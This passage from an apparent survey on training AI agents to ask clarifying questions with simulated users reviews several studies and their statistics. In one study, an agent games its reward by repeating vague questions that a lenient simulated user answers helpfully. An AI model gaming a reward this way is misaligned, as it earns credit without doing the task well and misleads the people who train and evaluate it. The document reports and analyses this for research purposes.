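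With 30 tasks, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and a pass rate near 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The improvement in precision is encouraging because an agent that only asked more often would not usually ask more accurately. The transfer between software and databases also suggests that the model learned more than a list of typical database gaps.

The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve itself. Every task contained gaps, and both kinds of task used the same question tool, which rejects broad questions. The model could have learned instead that gaps are always present and that narrow questions work. Both lessons would carry over to the other kind of task, but the first would be wrong for most requests that are complete.

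Adding complete tasks to the training would help only if the penalty for irrelevant questions were large enough. Suppose an agent always opens with one question, and on incomplete tasks with four gaps the question is relevant half the time. The agent gains an average of 0.225 points on those tasks and loses 0.1 on complete ones, so the habit raises its average score as long as more than 31% of the training tasks are incomplete. A developer who expected gaps in only one request in ten would need to make about one training task in ten incomplete or raise the penalty.

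### Practising with simulated users

Training with a simulated user can account for the drawbacks of asking questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents on SWE-bench and a web-research benchmark. Their reward combined task success, the effort that questions demanded of the user, and how well the agent followed the user's preferences. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that this approach starts by rewriting precise requests as vague ones, and says the resulting agent asks only when necessary.

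The trained agents outperformed other models, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points. Unlike GPT-5, they had trained with this kind of user and reward, so the comparison shows that agents can learn these habits but not that the habits would suit real clients. A follow-up study with people also supported training agents with feedback about the user's experience.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general framework for such training, with exercises that include clarifying what a user wants, planning trips and using tools. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) treats such training as a trade-off between completing the task and keeping the user satisfied, since passive agents fail to adapt to what users want and agents that rely too much on feedback annoy them.

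The simulated user can also be too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded an agent for the information its questions obtained. In early experiments, the agent soon learned to repeat vague questions because the simulated user answered them with useful details. These questions earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks that required precise ones. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the ordinary one for testing.

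A simulated user that gives bad answers can train an agent to ask too few questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewarded questions for the information they gained and compared three models as the simulated user. The trained agent asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the user, 86% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and only 46% with a 3-billion-parameter model. The smallest model had the same information about what the user wanted, but it probably gave answers that contradicted that information, so good questions went unrewarded and the agent learned to ask less often.

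Real users fall between these extremes and often answer only part of a question. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, reproduced this by randomly deleting sentences from a simulated user's replies. The tasks involved retail service and travel bookings rather than code. With 40% of sentences deleted, an agent trained on complete replies succeeded on 41.2% of the retail tasks, down from 53.9%. Training on incomplete replies did not help, as an agent trained that way succeeded on 39.2%.

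Asking more questions did not help either. On the booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a reply with deleted text. Success rose by 1.9 percentage points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for a trained one. The main difficulty was recognising what was missing. The agent marked as missing about half of the details it had already received, and telling it which details were really missing did not make it act on them. A single well-timed request recovered far more than asking every time something was lost.

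Bao and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for recovering lost details, but the agent recovered them too rarely for the reward to change its behaviour. Rewarding it for keeping an accurate list of what was missing worked no better.

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent asked the right question about "inactive" and later broke the export's file format, training would discourage the question along with the bug. Bao and colleagues developed STAGPO to address this. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then finds points in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation, and gives extra credit to the actions that led to better results from there.

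With 40% of sentences deleted, the smaller of the two models succeeded on 76.8% of booking tasks after STAGPO training, compared with 72.0% after ordinary GRPO. The larger one succeeded on 81.5%, compared with 74.8%. Three runs of a single configuration had differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller model's 4.8-point gain is within the range of chance and the larger model's 6.7-point gain is barely outside it. The STAGPO agents began with a short supervised stage that the ordinary GRPO agents lacked. That stage is unlikely to explain the gains by itself, because agents that began with the same stage and then trained with UserRL's method succeeded on only 57.9% and 59.1% of tasks.
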